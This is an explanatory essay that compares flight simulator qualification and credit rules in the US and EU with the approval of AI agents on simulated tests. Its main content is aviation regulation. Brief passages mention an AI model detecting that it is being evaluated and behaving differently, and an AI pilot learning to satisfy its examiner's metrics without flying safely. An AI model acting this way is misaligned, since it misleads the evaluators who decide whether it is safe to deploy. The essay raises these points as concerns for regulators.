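# Flight simulator certification as a model for approving AI agents on simulated tests

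## What it means for simulated hours to count as real ones

An airline pilot who has learned a new type of airliner in a simulator may fly the real aircraft for the first time on a scheduled passenger flight. Aviation regulators permit this because they grade flight simulators against measurements from the aircraft and let the better ones replace much of the training and testing once done in the air. US rules require an experienced check pilot in the cockpit for the newcomer's early flights (*A pilot fresh from the sim gets a real world test*, Air Facts Journal, 2022).

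A regulator approving AI agents might want a similar arrangement. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as browsers, databases or code. Agents can now finish some jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, often with nobody checking each step. Testing them on real accounts and customers exposes people to the mistakes the tests are meant to find. Simulated tests avoid this risk, but a regulator who relies on them needs some reason to believe that the results will hold in real use.

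The question is whether simulated tests could replace live trials of agents, and if so, how many. Aviation has answered a similar question in detail for pilots, but parts of its answer depend on things that agents lack.

### Credit, fidelity and two kinds of sandbox

*Credit* is the amount of required real-world experience or testing that simulated work may replace. For example, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days, and US federal regulations (published online as the eCFR) allow the pilot to make all three in an approved simulator. A qualified person must occupy every crew position, and the crew must reach each landing as it would in a normal flight, without using the simulator's function for jumping the aircraft to a new position.

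Some training must be done in a simulator. The eCFR's *Training Program* requires US airlines to use one for training in low-altitude wind shear, a sudden change of wind near the ground. Seeking out wind shear in a real airliner would be dangerous.

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulation reproduces the features of the real setting that matter for a stated use. The use matters because a device good enough for practising radio procedures may be useless for practising landings.

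A *test environment* is the agent's equivalent of a flight simulator, made up of the simulated tools, data, users and rules that evaluators run the agent with. A *live trial* is a limited period in which the agent acts on real systems or people so that evaluators can assess its behavior.

Many people call a test environment a sandbox, but the word also has a legal meaning. A technical sandbox is an isolated environment from which the agent's actions cannot reach the outside world. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement under which an authority supervises the real use of a new product, usually for a fixed time and sometimes under relaxed rules. The technical sandbox resembles a flight simulator, and the regulatory sandbox resembles a pilot's first passenger flights beside a check pilot. A law that requires "sandbox testing" without defining it could therefore mean testing with no exposure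 to the public or with substantial exposure.

### Device, programme and person

Aviation authorities make three separate decisions before simulated work counts, and each rests on different evidence.

A *flight simulation training device* (FSTD) is any device that a regulator has qualified for pilot training, testing or checking, from a fixed panel to a moving full flight simulator. *Qualification* is the regulator's finding that the device matches its reference aircraft closely enough for listed tasks. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, gathered its requirements for these devices into a single rule, which FAA (2006) explains. Qualification does not assess any pilot. Before an airline can use a qualified device, the eCFR also requires approval for its use in that airline's programme, for the aircraft type and for the particular manoeuvre. Several airlines can share one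 simulator, each under its own approval.

The FAA then approves the training programme in two stages. An airline submits an outline of its curriculum, and initial approval lets it begin training. The FAA then evaluates the training and grants final approval only if the airline shows that people who complete the course can do their jobs. Results still matter after final approval. Trainees who progress quickly may take their flight check before they have completed the scheduled hours, but if trainees at a base fail 20 percent of these early checks over six months, everyone there must complete the scheduled hours until the base's training improves.

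Finally, an examiner tests the pilot. To serve as captain, a pilot must have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months and, in the past six, either passed another check or completed an approved simulator course. The check covers manoeuvres and emergencies listed in the eCFR. The pilot can take it in an approved simulator, although the examiner may require certain manoeuvres, such as an engine failure on take-off, in the real aeroplane. The examiner also has to judge the pilot's prudence and care in situations that have no set procedure. Once a year, the captain must also pass a line check on a flight over a typical part of the airline's routes.

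Examiners also need credentials. The European Union's (2026) aircrew rules let a "synthetic flight examiner" conduct the test for a type rating, the qualification to fly a particular aircraft type, in a full flight simulator. For multi-pilot aeroplanes, the examiner must have at least 1,500 hours as a pilot of such aircraft and 50 hours as a simulator instructor on the type. An AI agent's examiner is often a script or another AI model, and a regulator would need some equivalent assurance about it.

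People who speak of "certifying an agent in a sandbox" tend to treat these decisions as one. They may mean that somebody has compared the sandbox with the live setting, that an agent has passed the scenarios in it, or that the developer has a sound procedure for choosing scenarios, grading the runs and retesting after each change. A claim about how an agent will behave in live use needs all three. Suppose an agent handles 98 percent of cases correctly in a mock-up of a bank's customer service desk. If no simulated customer ever lies, the score is little evidence of how the agent would handle fraud. Even a perfect mock-up would provide no evidence about a newer version of the agent that has never run in it.

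Much of the simulator credit in aviation is for training, which gives the pilot new skills. An AI agent, by contrast, usually reaches the regulator with most of its training done, and the regulator wants a forecast of how it will behave. The check that a pilot takes in a simulator is therefore a better precedent for crediting an agent's simulated hours than the course that comes before it.

### The 1980 rule

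US regulators let simulators replace flying in stages. The preamble to the FAA's *Advanced Simulation* (1980) dates the first step to 1954, when US airlines were allowed to conduct all but four manoeuvres of the proficiency check in a simulator. After manufacturers added a view out of the window, rule changes in 1973 cut the time a pilot had to train in the aircraft to about an hour and a half for an airline transport pilot certificate, which a US airline captain must hold. In 1978 the FAA began to count simulated landings towards those a pilot must make every 90 days.

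The 1980 rule went much further. It added Appendix H to Part 121, the part of the federal regulations that governs airlines, and tied the amount of credit to the quality of the simulator. Its three phases correspond to today's simulator levels B, C and D. A Phase I simulator served mainly to keep qualified pilots current in landings. Phase II covered experienced pilots who were moving between similar aircraft or from co-pilot to captain. Phase III covered everything except instruction on the parked aeroplane, the line check and supervised experience on airline flights. Candidates for the airline transport certificate still needed 1,500 hours as pilots, so even in Phase III they had already flown a good deal.

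The case was partly economic, since the FAA estimated that full adoption would save more than 73 million gallons of fuel a year. There was also a safety argument, which carries over to agents rather well. US airlines had suffered 67 training accidents since 1962, six of them fatal, so practice in the aircraft was itself dangerous. It was also poor preparation for the events that mattered. Accident records suggested to the FAA that most crews who crashed could fly the required manoeuvres well but had failed to deal with an abnormal situation, often in bad weather, which instructors in real aircraft avoided. A live trial of an agent has the same weakness. Weeks may pass without a serious fraud attempt or a corrupted database, whereas a test environment can present hundreds of them in an afternoon.

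The FAA received 28 comments on its proposal before the deadline, four of them opposed. One objection was that people in a simulator grow complacent because they know it cannot crash. The FAA replied that almost the opposite was true. It argued that fear is not what makes pilots fly well, and that a simulated crash in front of one's employer is a strong deterrent. It added that a check pilot would supervise each new captain's first airline flights in any case. This last point is the most convincing, since it would hold even if the FAA had misjudged trainees' psychology.

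The objection is harder to dismiss for AI agents. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may then behave differently. The FAA counted on the pressure of being observed to make pilots take the simulator seriously, but a regulator should worry if an agent's good behaviour depends on being observed.

Another commenter complained that the FAA had not shown that the plan would maintain safety. The FAA cited two operational studies, pointed out that astronauts had landed on the moon without having flown the craft before, and noted that the commenter had offered no data on how safety would suffer. This is not a strong answer, because a few astronauts are weak evidence about airline crews, and it seems odd to ask the objector for data when the regulator is proposing the change. The FAA did have a 26-year record of giving partial credit for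 simulator time and expanding the simulator's role step by step, whereas regulators of AI agents start without such a record.

By 2006 most major US airlines did most or all of their training and checking in simulators, and the FAA described the permissible share as "up to 100%", depending on the simulator's level. The rule is a little stricter. Under the July 2026 text in CustomsMobile's *Appendix H to Part 121*, simulators of the two highest levels can cover all of a pilot's flight training and checking except the operating experience gained on airline flights, the line check and the visual inspection of the aircraft. Each crew must also complete at least four hours of simulated airline flying as a transition to real flights, including one entirely normal trip from pushback to arrival and another with abnormal and emergency events. Designers of agent tests naturally concentrate on emergencies,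 but they could also include a routine task in which nothing goes wrong.

The practice has spread well beyond the United States. Airbus offers "zero flight time" training on its *Type Rating* page, in which a simulator session replaces the usual practice take-offs and landings in the aircraft.

### Comparisons between AI and pilots

Some people in aviation already advocate approving AI the way regulators approve pilots. Mark Roboff, then chairman of an industry committee on standards for AI in aircraft, made the case in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety*. His committee had found no clear way to certify neural networks under existing aerospace standards, largely because engineers cannot read a network as they read ordinary code. Roboff replied that nobody can read a pilot's neurons either, and that examiners trust pilots because of ground school and the check ride, a test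 flight with an examiner on board. He compared ground school to asking whether an AI system's training data represent the real world, and the check ride to asking what simulators and test procedures should verify its performance.

Roboff had in mind approving AI that flies aircraft or manages air traffic on the evidence of its behaviour. This seems a sound reply to the complaint about unreadable networks, since regulators already license people, who are opaque too. But his second match groups the simulator with the test, whereas aviation authorities qualify the simulator first and separately. The analogy also leaves out why a short check ride can be so informative. Human pilots have similar bodies, learn in similar ways and arrive with a logbook, so an examiner can infer a good deal from one session. An examiner who watches an agent succeed at a dozen tasks has much weaker grounds for predicting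 how it will do on the next one.

Researchers at the University of Stuttgart have partly built a flight school for AI pilots. ILS Stuttgart's *Trusting AI Pilots* describes a set-up based on a commercially available flight simulator. Its scenarios range from basic manoeuvres to complex emergencies and are written in a machine-readable language. An electronic flight instructor demonstrates each scenario, and the AI pilot learns by observing and imitating the demonstration. An electronic examiner then uses a rolling mean and a rolling standard deviation to track how far the flight strays from its target values. It assesses safety, stability, control inputs, mission success and the economy of the flight. The researchers automated both roles because they assumed that an AI system would need far more repetitions than a human student.

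The proposal is more modest than the phrase "AI flight school" suggests. It would add this training and checking to the usual software assurance, and it leaves open whether this could one day lead to a licence. A regulator might still object that the examiner's feedback is also used in the AI pilot's reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system to earn higher scores. A pass would then show that the AI pilot has learned to do well on the examiner's measurements, which is probably related to flying safely but is not the same thing. Human students also learn what their examiners like, but they cannot take the test thousands of times. For a licensing decision, the regulator would want scenarios and an examiner that had played no part in the training.

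Both comparisons concern AI that flies, so anyone who doubts a simulator can check it against measurements of the real aircraft. Proposals to certify agents for office work or customer service have no equivalent reference for checking their simulations.

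## How regulators grade a flight simulator

In the United States, Part 60 of the federal aviation regulations sets the rules for checking a simulator against its aircraft. It covers full flight simulators and the simpler flight training devices. The eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) gives the text as amended to July 2026. Broadly, an airline or training centre obtains measurements of the real aircraft, repeats the same manoeuvres in the simulator and shows the FAA that the results agree. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge whether it behaves like the aircraft.

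### The sponsor and its data

Every simulator has a single sponsor, usually an airline, pilot school or training centre with an FAA certificate. The sponsor can pay other firms to maintain the simulator or prepare its paperwork, but remains responsible for the result. It needs an FAA-approved quality management system, and it must use at least one of its simulators in its own training programme every year. If it also sponsors a simulator that no certificated organisation trains in, a pilot who has flown the aircraft within the past 12 months must confirm in writing each year that the simulator still handles like the real one.

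Under these conditions, people who know the aircraft keep working with the simulator, and the organisation that depends on it is responsible for its accuracy. But the sponsor has paid for the simulator and wants it to pass, so the FAA also does its own evaluation.

The sponsor's evidence starts with *validation data*, the measurements of the real aircraft that the sponsor will check the simulator against. Section 60.13 requires the manufacturer's flight-test data. It also requires relevant data from after the FAA approved the aircraft's design, such as data on a later safety modification that changed how the aircraft handles. The sponsor may add data from other parties' flight tests, and the FAA can accept predictions, engineering simulations or public data for particular purposes.

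Flight-test data are useful for grading a simulator only if the test can be repeated in it. For each manoeuvre, the test plan therefore has to specify the pilot's control inputs, the weather, the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and the starting conditions. The supplier must present the data without adjustment, apart from explained corrections for known calibration errors. The FAA notes that inexperienced suppliers often send irrelevant or badly labelled data, and that it has had to refuse such submissions.

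### An objective test, worked through

The sponsor assembles its evidence in a *qualification test guide* (QTG), which lists the simulator's results beside the aircraft data and the allowed tolerances. For each test, the guide gives the starting conditions, instructions for running the test by hand, the page number of the aircraft data and the dated simulator result. If the sponsor runs the tests at the simulator factory, it must repeat at least a third of them at the training site.

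One of the simplest tests concerns the minimum unstick speed, which is the lowest speed at which the aeroplane can lift off the runway. The table of tests in the Federal Register (2016) allows a difference of 3 knots either way. Suppose the manufacturer's test aircraft lifted off at 120 knots. (This speed is invented, but the tolerance is real.) The simulator passes if

|simulator speed − aircraft speed| ≤ 3 knots,

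so any speed from 117 to 123 knots will do. A simulator that lifts off at 122 knots passes, and one that lifts off at 125 knots fails. The sponsor must also show that the simulated aeroplane was in the right configuration and flight condition, since a model with two errors could produce the right speed by accident.

Many tests compare several quantities at once. In a normal take-off, the simulator's airspeed must stay within 3 knots of the aircraft's and its height within 20 feet. Its pitch angle and its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) must each stay within 1.5 degrees. The sponsor plots the whole manoeuvre against time, and the simulator must match the aircraft throughout.

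The FAA also checks the feel of the controls. In one method that it accepts for the two highest levels of simulator, the tester displaces a control, lets go and records how it swings back and forth before settling. The time until the simulator's control first crosses its resting position must be within 10 percent of the aircraft's. The duration of the next full swing must be within 20 percent, and the tolerance grows by 10 percentage points for each swing after that. The tester ignores swings smaller than 5 percent of the initial displacement. The number of larger overshoots may differ from the aircraft's by one at most.

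Tolerances exist because mathematical models and flight measurements are both inexact. The tolerance is smaller when the reference is itself a simulation. A manufacturer that has made a small change to an aircraft may ask to supplement its flight tests with results from an engineering simulator, which the FAA can audit. The training simulator must then generally match those results to within 40 percent of the normal tolerance, such as 1.2 knots instead of 3 for a take-off speed. Both simulators use the same underlying models, so their results should be almost identical.

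The FAA accepts a comparison with another simulation, in place of flight data, only for incremental changes to an aircraft already measured in flight. It also demands closer agreement in these cases. Two simulations that share a mistake can agree closely and both be wrong. The rule is a useful precedent for AI testing, where it is often easier to compare one simulation with another than with real use.

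The tolerances do not fully determine the grade. FAA guidance calls for engineering judgment and treats a test as failed when the result "clearly" falls outside the tolerance. If a problem appears during an evaluation, the remedy may be to repeat the test or amend the QTG. Some discretion is unavoidable because the fault may lie in the aircraft data or the test setup, but that discretion makes a pass harder for an outsider to interpret.

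Since the tests are public, a manufacturer could in principle tune a simulator to pass them and neglect how it behaves under other conditions. The FAA forbids this and requires the mathematical model to be correct beyond the test points too. AI developers face the same temptation with published benchmarks. A fixed list of measurements is a poor way to catch this kind of tuning, which is a good reason to have a pilot fly the simulator as well.

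### The pilots' judgment and the certificate

The sponsor chooses a pilot qualified on the aircraft to fly all the operational tasks relevant to the level the sponsor wants. If the aircraft is too new for that, a pilot qualified on a similar one may do it. The pilot, or someone with suitable training, also checks the cockpit and the simulated systems. The sponsor's representative then signs a statement that the simulator represents the aircraft within its normal range of flight, and notes any exceptions.

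In the FAA's own evaluation, an FAA pilot flies the simulator to check whether it works properly over a typical session and simulates each required task satisfactorily. The pilot may notice that landings feel wrong even though every recorded value is within tolerance. But this judgment depends on the pilot's memory of the real aircraft, and two pilots may disagree. The FAA requires a simulator to pass both the measurements and the pilot's evaluation, so one that feels right but fails its measurements does not qualify.

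After a successful evaluation, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification. It lists the aircraft's make, model, series and configuration (including the engine model), the simulator's level and the tasks for which the simulator is qualified. The sponsor may leave some tasks out. The eCFR's examples are wind shear training and circling approaches, in which the pilot approaches one runway and then turns to land on another. Anyone who wants to use the simulator beyond its qualification needs a further evaluation. The FAA does not have to observe every listed task, so the list depends partly on the sponsor's own testing.

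A simulator that misses one requirement can still qualify at a lower level. If a simulator fails the sound tests for Level D, the highest level, the FAA could qualify it at Level C.

Finally, the sponsor adds the results of the FAA-witnessed tests to the QTG, which becomes the *master QTG*. Later evaluations check the simulator against this document, which can reveal gradual changes that its daily users may not notice.

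### Levels A to D and the simpler devices

Full flight simulators have four levels, and the FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016 reference copy) lists the minimum requirements for each.

| Feature | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Pitch, roll, up and down | Same as A | All six directions of movement | Same as C |
| Field of view | 45° by 30° for each pilot | Same as A | 176° by 36° | Same as C |
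| Longest delay compared with the aircraft | 300 milliseconds | Same as A | 100 milliseconds for motion and instruments, 120 for the view | Same as C |
| Aerodynamic effects near the ground | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside scenes | Night | Night | Night, dusk and day | Same as C |
| Sound | Sounds that result from the pilot's actions | Same as A | Also rain, windscreen wipers and other significant noises | Also a comparison with recordings from the aircraft |
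| Normal landings | Not included | Recurrent training only | Included | Included |

The landing row shows how a technical requirement limits what a simulator can be used for. A wing's lift and drag change close to the ground, which affects the last seconds before touchdown. A Level A simulator need not reproduce this *ground effect*, so pilots receive no credit for landings in it. A Level B simulator does reproduce it, but with a narrow view and slower responses. It may qualify for landings only to train pilots who already hold the relevant qualification.

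Levels C and D have the same minimum standards for motion, delay and outside view. Level D adds requirements mostly for what the pilot hears and feels. The sponsor must compare the loudness and frequency of cockpit sounds with recordings, and the simulator must reproduce the characteristic vibrations that help a pilot judge the state of the aircraft. It must also model subtler aerodynamic effects, such as those of the airframe bending under load.

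Flight training devices rank below these simulators. The FAA's reference copy covers Levels 4 to 7, with 7 the highest, and sets separate requirements and tests for them. A Level 7 device has separate checks for its airport scenes, sound system and instructor's controls. For some Level 5 devices that represent small aeroplanes, the FAA provides alternative data for a whole class, such as those with a single piston engine. These data are a much looser reference than the flight-test record of a particular airliner.

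Since 2016, a sponsor that wants to offer some kinds of dangerous-weather and loss-of-control training has had to meet extra standards. According to the FAA's *Air Carrier Training*, the new rule set the fidelity needed for enhanced training, including recovery from stalls and upsets. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. A Level C or D simulator that qualifies for full stall training must model angles at least ten degrees beyond the one at which the aircraft has clearly stalled. If the sponsor chooses not to meet this standard, training must end when the stall warning sounds.

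Upset training can take the simulator into flight conditions for which nobody has good measurements. The instructor's screen must therefore show, in real time, how far the current manoeuvre is from the model's validated range. It must also show how much confidence the underlying data deserve, since some come from flight tests and others from wind tunnels or analysis. A designer of agent tests could borrow this idea by warning the evaluator when a scenario moves into a part of the test environment that nobody has compared with real use.

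### Keeping a qualification and losing it

A simulator can match its aircraft less closely as its parts wear out or engineers change its software. Each year, the sponsor must therefore run the appropriate objective tests and carry out at least four evenly spaced inspections. The sponsor must also complete a functional check in the 24 hours before anyone uses the simulator to meet a training, testing or experience requirement.

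The FAA normally returns every 12 months, but it can extend the interval to up to 36 months if the sponsor's quality management system justifies it. A visit usually takes about four hours of simulator time. The evaluators spend roughly a third of it on 8 to 15 tests from the master QTG and the rest on flying a sample of tasks. They can also arrive without notice, and if the simulator is in use, they observe the session. A few tests a year would be weak evidence on their own, so the FAA relies heavily on the sponsor's own records.

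Instructors and examiners must log every fault they find. Nobody may knowingly use the simulator for a manoeuvre that requires a missing or broken component, but other training can continue. The sponsor generally has 30 days to repair or replace the part, and meanwhile must keep a list of current faults where users can see it. This is more practical than shutting down the whole device when one cockpit display fails, but it requires the instructor to know which parts matter for which tasks.

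Before using a simulator with a significant modification, the sponsor must notify the FAA, describe the expected effects, rerun the relevant tests and obtain acceptable results. If the FAA does not respond within 21 days, the sponsor may normally go ahead. Routine software changes that do not affect the simulator's performance or handling are exempt. The FAA can also order a modification for safety reasons, even if the simulator qualified under an older standard.

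A simulator automatically loses its qualification if an inspection is missed, if its master QTG is lost and not replaced within 30 days, or if it is moved and installed in a different location, "regardless of distance". The FAA then decides whether the simulator needs a full evaluation, a partial one or none. The FAA can also withdraw qualification if it concludes that a simulator no longer meets its standards, but it must give the sponsor at least seven days to respond. A withdrawal normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the sponsor receives notice, but in an emergency the FAA can act at once.

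A simulator that qualified before 31 May 2016 can generally be held to its original standards as long as it still meets them. If it loses its qualification for two years or more, it must meet current standards. Two simulators with the same letter may therefore have passed different tests, so the letter has to be read together with the date of qualification. Regulators of AI agents might find this arrangement hard to defend, because a test environment that was realistic two years ago may represent software that nobody uses any more.

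### Simulators for new aircraft

Airlines need trained crews before a new aircraft enters service, but manufacturers typically release their final data on the aircraft well after that. Section 60.21 therefore allows *interim qualification* on preliminary data. The sponsor submits predicted data that the manufacturer has checked against a limited set of flight tests, along with a description of the prediction method and the simulator's test results.

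The FAA also wants some reason to trust the predictions, so the manufacturer's report should illustrate the method's past success, for example by comparing its predictions of an earlier aircraft's characteristics with the final measurements. The first flight tests should include manoeuvres that are essential for training, such as coping with an engine failure.

Interim qualification normally ends after two years. The sponsor must apply for ordinary qualification within 12 months of the final data's release, and in any case within the two years, unless the FAA agrees otherwise. In the meantime, pilots train partly on the manufacturer's predictions of how the aircraft will fly. This seems reasonable for aircraft because manufacturers have made such predictions many times and can show how accurate they were. A regulator considering provisional approval for an agent's test environment could ask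 its builder for the same kind of record, though few builders would have one at first.

### Europe's 14 grades

The European Union is moving from a single level for each device to a profile that grades 14 features separately. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) introduces this profile, called the *FSTD capability signature* (FCS). Most of the regulation applies from 30 April 2028.

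Each feature receives one of four grades. "Specific" (S) is the highest, followed by "representative" (R) and "generic" (G). "None" (N) usually means the feature is absent or unavailable for training. The grades also determine how precisely the certificate identifies the simulated aircraft. For features such as handling and sound, an S refers to an exact variant, an R to an aircraft type, and a G only to a group of aircraft with, for example, the same engine configuration.

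Many European training rules will still mention the old levels, so the Commission provides a table of equivalents. These are its entries for three standards of full flight simulator and for the FTD 2, a simpler training device for aeroplanes.

| Feature | FTD 2 | Level B standard | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck layout and structure | S | S | S | S |
| Flight control forces and hardware | R | R | S | S |
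| Flight control systems operation | S | S | S | S |
| Aircraft systems | S | S | S | S |
| Performance and handling on the ground | N | R | S | S |
| Performance and handling in ground effect | G | R | S | S |
| Performance and handling out of ground effect | G | R | S | S |
| Sound | G | G | **R** | **S** |
| Vibration | N | R | **R** | **S** |
| Motion | N | R | S | S |
| Outside view | N | G | **R** | **S** |
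| Navigation | S | S | S | S |
| Atmosphere and weather | N | G | S | S |
| Operating sites and terrain | N | G | S | S |

Levels C and D differ only in sound, vibration and the outside view. This does not exactly match the American levels, because the FAA's general requirements for the outside view are the same at both.

The FTD 2 column illustrates why Europe wants a profile. The device has no motion and no outside view, yet it matches a Level D simulator on four features, including the aircraft's systems and navigation. It would be useless for practising a landing, but it may be as good as a far more expensive machine for learning what to do when a hydraulic pump fails. A single scale hides this strength because it places the device near the bottom.

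The Commission explains that a simulator's type and level have so far determined what pilots may do in it, but that the technology has since advanced. It wants training organisations to be able to choose the most suitable device for each task. It cites guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, which recommends basing qualification on features and their fidelity. Under the new rules, an organisation may use a device for an exercise only if the device's features are good enough for the pilot to develop or demonstrate the skill. The rules still restrict the choice of device for some exercises. On the test for a multi-pilot aeroplane, for instance, wind shear at take-off or landing requires a full flight simulator.

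A strong feature cannot make up for a weak one. Where a rule still requires a Level C simulator, a substitute must equal or exceed the Level C grade on each of the 14 features. A device with perfect sound but a generic outside view would not qualify.

The profile also has weaknesses. If a device simulates some aircraft systems better than others, the certificate shows the highest grade with an asterisk, and the user has to consult a separate equipment list for the rest. Many existing simulators will receive an "assigned" signature, which the authority takes from a conversion table. The authority does no new evaluation unless the device predates certain standards, so an assigned signature adds little information to the old level. The new system also gives training organisations more work, because they must determine what each exercise needs instead of checking a letter.

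Even so, the profile seems a better model for AI testing than the single level. A test environment might reproduce a company's database exactly but its customers badly. An overall grade of "medium" would mislead a regulator about both. Separate grades would show which results deserve some trust.

The European rules for keeping a qualification resemble the American ones. The operator runs the full set of objective tests in each 12-month period and the subjective tests in each 24-month period. The authority returns each year unless it has agreed to a longer interval of up to 36 months. An interim qualification can last up to three years, and the certificate marks the affected features as "interim".

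### What the method takes for granted

All these procedures assume that a particular aircraft exists independently of the simulator and that a test pilot can fly it with instruments on board to measure it. If another pilot repeats the manoeuvre at the same weight, in similar air and with the same control movements, the aircraft will respond in nearly the same way. That repeatability makes a 3-knot tolerance meaningful. If the aircraft lifted off at 110 knots one day and 130 the next under the same conditions, no simulator could meaningfully pass or fail.

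An aircraft also has a known set of controls and a known range of speeds, weights and altitudes. It responds smoothly within most of that range, so if the simulator matches the aircraft well at two speeds, that is decent evidence that it matches at the speeds between them. Near a stall the aircraft no longer responds smoothly, so the FAA's requirements there are longer.

One aircraft can also represent many others. Manufacturers collect most validation data on the first version of a new type and use them for every simulator of that type. Individual aircraft vary, and the FAA lists this variation among the typical problems with cockpit sound recordings, but the differences are small enough for evaluators to allow for them.

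The aircraft stays the same or changes in announced steps, and the FAA has rules for when a change requires new measurements. If the same type of engine receives a thrust rating at least 5 percent above, or at least 15 percent below, any that flight tests have validated, the sponsor generally needs new flight-test data. A sponsor that learns of new data about the aircraft has 10 days to notify the FAA and 45 days to give a schedule for updating the simulator or a reason for not doing so.

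An agent's workplace is a different kind of reference from an aircraft. At the bank's customer service desk, an evaluator could copy the software and measure the copy's accuracy quite precisely, at least until the next update. Customers are harder to copy, because two people may react differently to the same answer, and the same person may react differently next month after learning how the agent works. Fraudsters will deliberately change their approach once they discover what the agent catches. The evaluator could still compare simulated customers with a record of how real customers behaved over some period, but nobody could say in advance how long that comparison would remain valid.

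## What credit a graded simulator earns and what flying remains

A simulator's level limits how much flying it can replace, but the regulator also considers the pilot's flying experience. An experienced airline pilot can train for a new type of jet entirely in a simulator. A beginner who wants a private helicopter licence can count only a few simulator hours, however good the simulator is. Both must still do some flying in a real aircraft, and in airline service a more experienced pilot supervises the first flights.

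### What a level is worth to a US airline

Appendix H to Part 121 lists the credit for each simulator level. Under the July 2026 text in the eCFR's *Part 121* (2026), pilots can use a Level B simulator for their 90-day take-offs and landings, training in night take-offs and landings, and most landings in a proficiency check. At Levels C and D, they can do all flight training and checking in the simulator, apart from the few exceptions already described, such as the line check. They can also use it to take the practical test for the airline transport pilot certificate.

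Level D earns no more credit than Level C under these rules. An airline that pays for more accurate sound and vibration may get better training, but its pilots must still do the same amount of flying afterwards.

The Level B credit for landings matters because a captain's proficiency check normally includes at least two landings in the aeroplane, even if a simulator covers the other manoeuvres. Without a simulator of at least Level B, an airline would have to provide a real aeroplane for every captain's check. The FAA imposed a similar condition in 1973, when it first let captains fly parts of the check in a simulator with an outside view.

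In 1996, the FAA's *Advanced Simulation Plan Revisions* extended Level C credit to initial and upgrade training for co-pilots, 16 years after the rule that created Appendix H.

Level C and D credit also depends on the people who run the sessions. Instructors and check pilots must have served for at least a year as instructors, check pilots or pilots of similar aeroplanes. They must also keep flying airline routes in the type they teach, or regularly observe such flights from the cockpit. They receive at least four hours of training each year, including on the simulator's limitations. They therefore know what current flights are like and can notice when a simulated one is unrealistic. Developers of AI agents could similarly have the people who grade simulated runs spend part of their time reviewing live cases.

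### Type-rating tests without the aircraft

A pilot's past experience matters most explicitly in Section 61.64 of the US regulations, which covers tests for type ratings. An applicant for a jet rating can take the entire test in a Level C or D simulator, apart from the preflight inspection. The eCFR's *Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* (2026) lists five kinds of experience, any one of which is enough for an unrestricted rating:

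- a type rating for another jet of the same class (such as multi-engine landplanes), with no supervised-experience limitation on it
- 1,000 hours in two different jets of that class
- appointment by the US armed forces as pilot in command of such a jet
- 500 hours in the type itself
- 2,000 hours in total, including 500 in turbine-powered aeroplanes of that class

An applicant with none of these can do part of the test in a real aircraft: the preflight inspection, a normal take-off, a normal instrument approach, a missed approach and a normal landing. The applicant can instead take the whole test in the simulator and accept a limitation on the certificate that bars them from commanding that type.

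To remove the limitation, the pilot must fly 25 hours in the real aircraft while performing the captain's duties. A fully qualified captain directly observes each flight and attests to it in writing. The pilot then presents the record to an examiner or an FAA office.

A pilot with little jet experience can pass the test entirely in a simulator, but under the limitation they can then serve only as a co-pilot until there is evidence from real flights. Even this co-pilot would not be a novice at a US airline, because US airlines can employ only pilots who hold an airline transport pilot certificate.

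Applicants for ratings on some other aircraft have fewer alternatives. For a powered-lift aircraft, which takes off vertically but cruises on wings, an applicant needs 500 hours in that type to avoid both the flying tasks and the limitation, and hours in other powered-lift types do not count. This is probably because there are few powered-lift types and they differ a good deal, so experience in one is weaker evidence of skill in another.

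Section 61.64 requires no supervised flying from an applicant who meets one of the five conditions for jets, so a pilot outside the airlines could pass the test in a simulator and then command the real jet without first flying it under supervision. Part 121 also requires supervised flying for airline pilots, and simulator time cannot replace it.

### The supervised hours that remain

Airlines call a pilot's first supervised flights *operating experience*. Before these begin, a newly hired pilot normally watches at least two complete flights from the cockpit's observer seat. The pilot then does the job on ordinary airline flights, supervised by a check pilot, for the number of hours given below.

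| Aeroplane | Pilot new to this group of aeroplanes | Captain changing type within the group | Co-pilot changing type within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston-engined | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Turboprop | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Jet | 25 | 25 | 15 |

The hours must include at least four complete flights, with the pilot at the controls for at least two. An FAA inspector also watches at least one flight by each pilot who is becoming a captain through initial or upgrade training.

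A simulator course increases these hours for some captains. A captain who changes type through an approved simulator course must complete the hours in the first column, which are 20 instead of 12 for a turboprop and 15 instead of 10 for a piston-engined aeroplane. The FAA seems to be asking for some of the real experience that the captain missed in training. A regulator of AI agents could likewise allow more simulated testing before deployment in exchange for closer supervision at the start.

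The check pilot must occupy one of the two pilot seats while a new captain gains this experience. If the captain is only changing aeroplane type, the check pilot can move to the observer seat once the captain has made two take-offs and landings in the aeroplane and has shown the ability to command it. A simulator score is not enough to relax the supervision in this way.

Airlines have a little flexibility in how pilots gain this experience, but every option involves real flying. Some pilots can replace up to half of their hours with extra take-offs and landings, one of each per hour, but pilots in initial jet training cannot. If an aeroplane is new to the airline, a pilot can also gain the experience on proving flights or on flights that move the aeroplane without passengers.

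The FAA requires flight attendants to complete five supervised hours, but time in a realistic cabin mock-up can replace half of them. Pilots receive no such credit, probably because mistakes in the cockpit are more dangerous and a mock-up cannot reproduce as much of the job.

The pilot must then complete 100 hours of airline flying, including the supervised hours, within 120 days of the test or proficiency check. The FAA calls this *consolidation*, becoming more proficient through practice. If the pilot falls behind, the airline can extend the period to 150 days, but only after refresher training or a supervised flight that shows the pilot is still proficient.

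Until a co-pilot has 100 hours on the type, the captain must make every take-off and landing in certain difficult conditions, unless the captain is a check pilot. These include reported wind shear, a crosswind above 15 knots and snow on the runway. At least one of the two pilots must normally have 75 hours of airline flying on the type, so that an airline does not pair two newcomers. The FAA does not treat simulator practice as equal to experience in the aircraft, even if the co-pilot has handled wind shear many times in the simulator.

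### Zero flight time training in Europe

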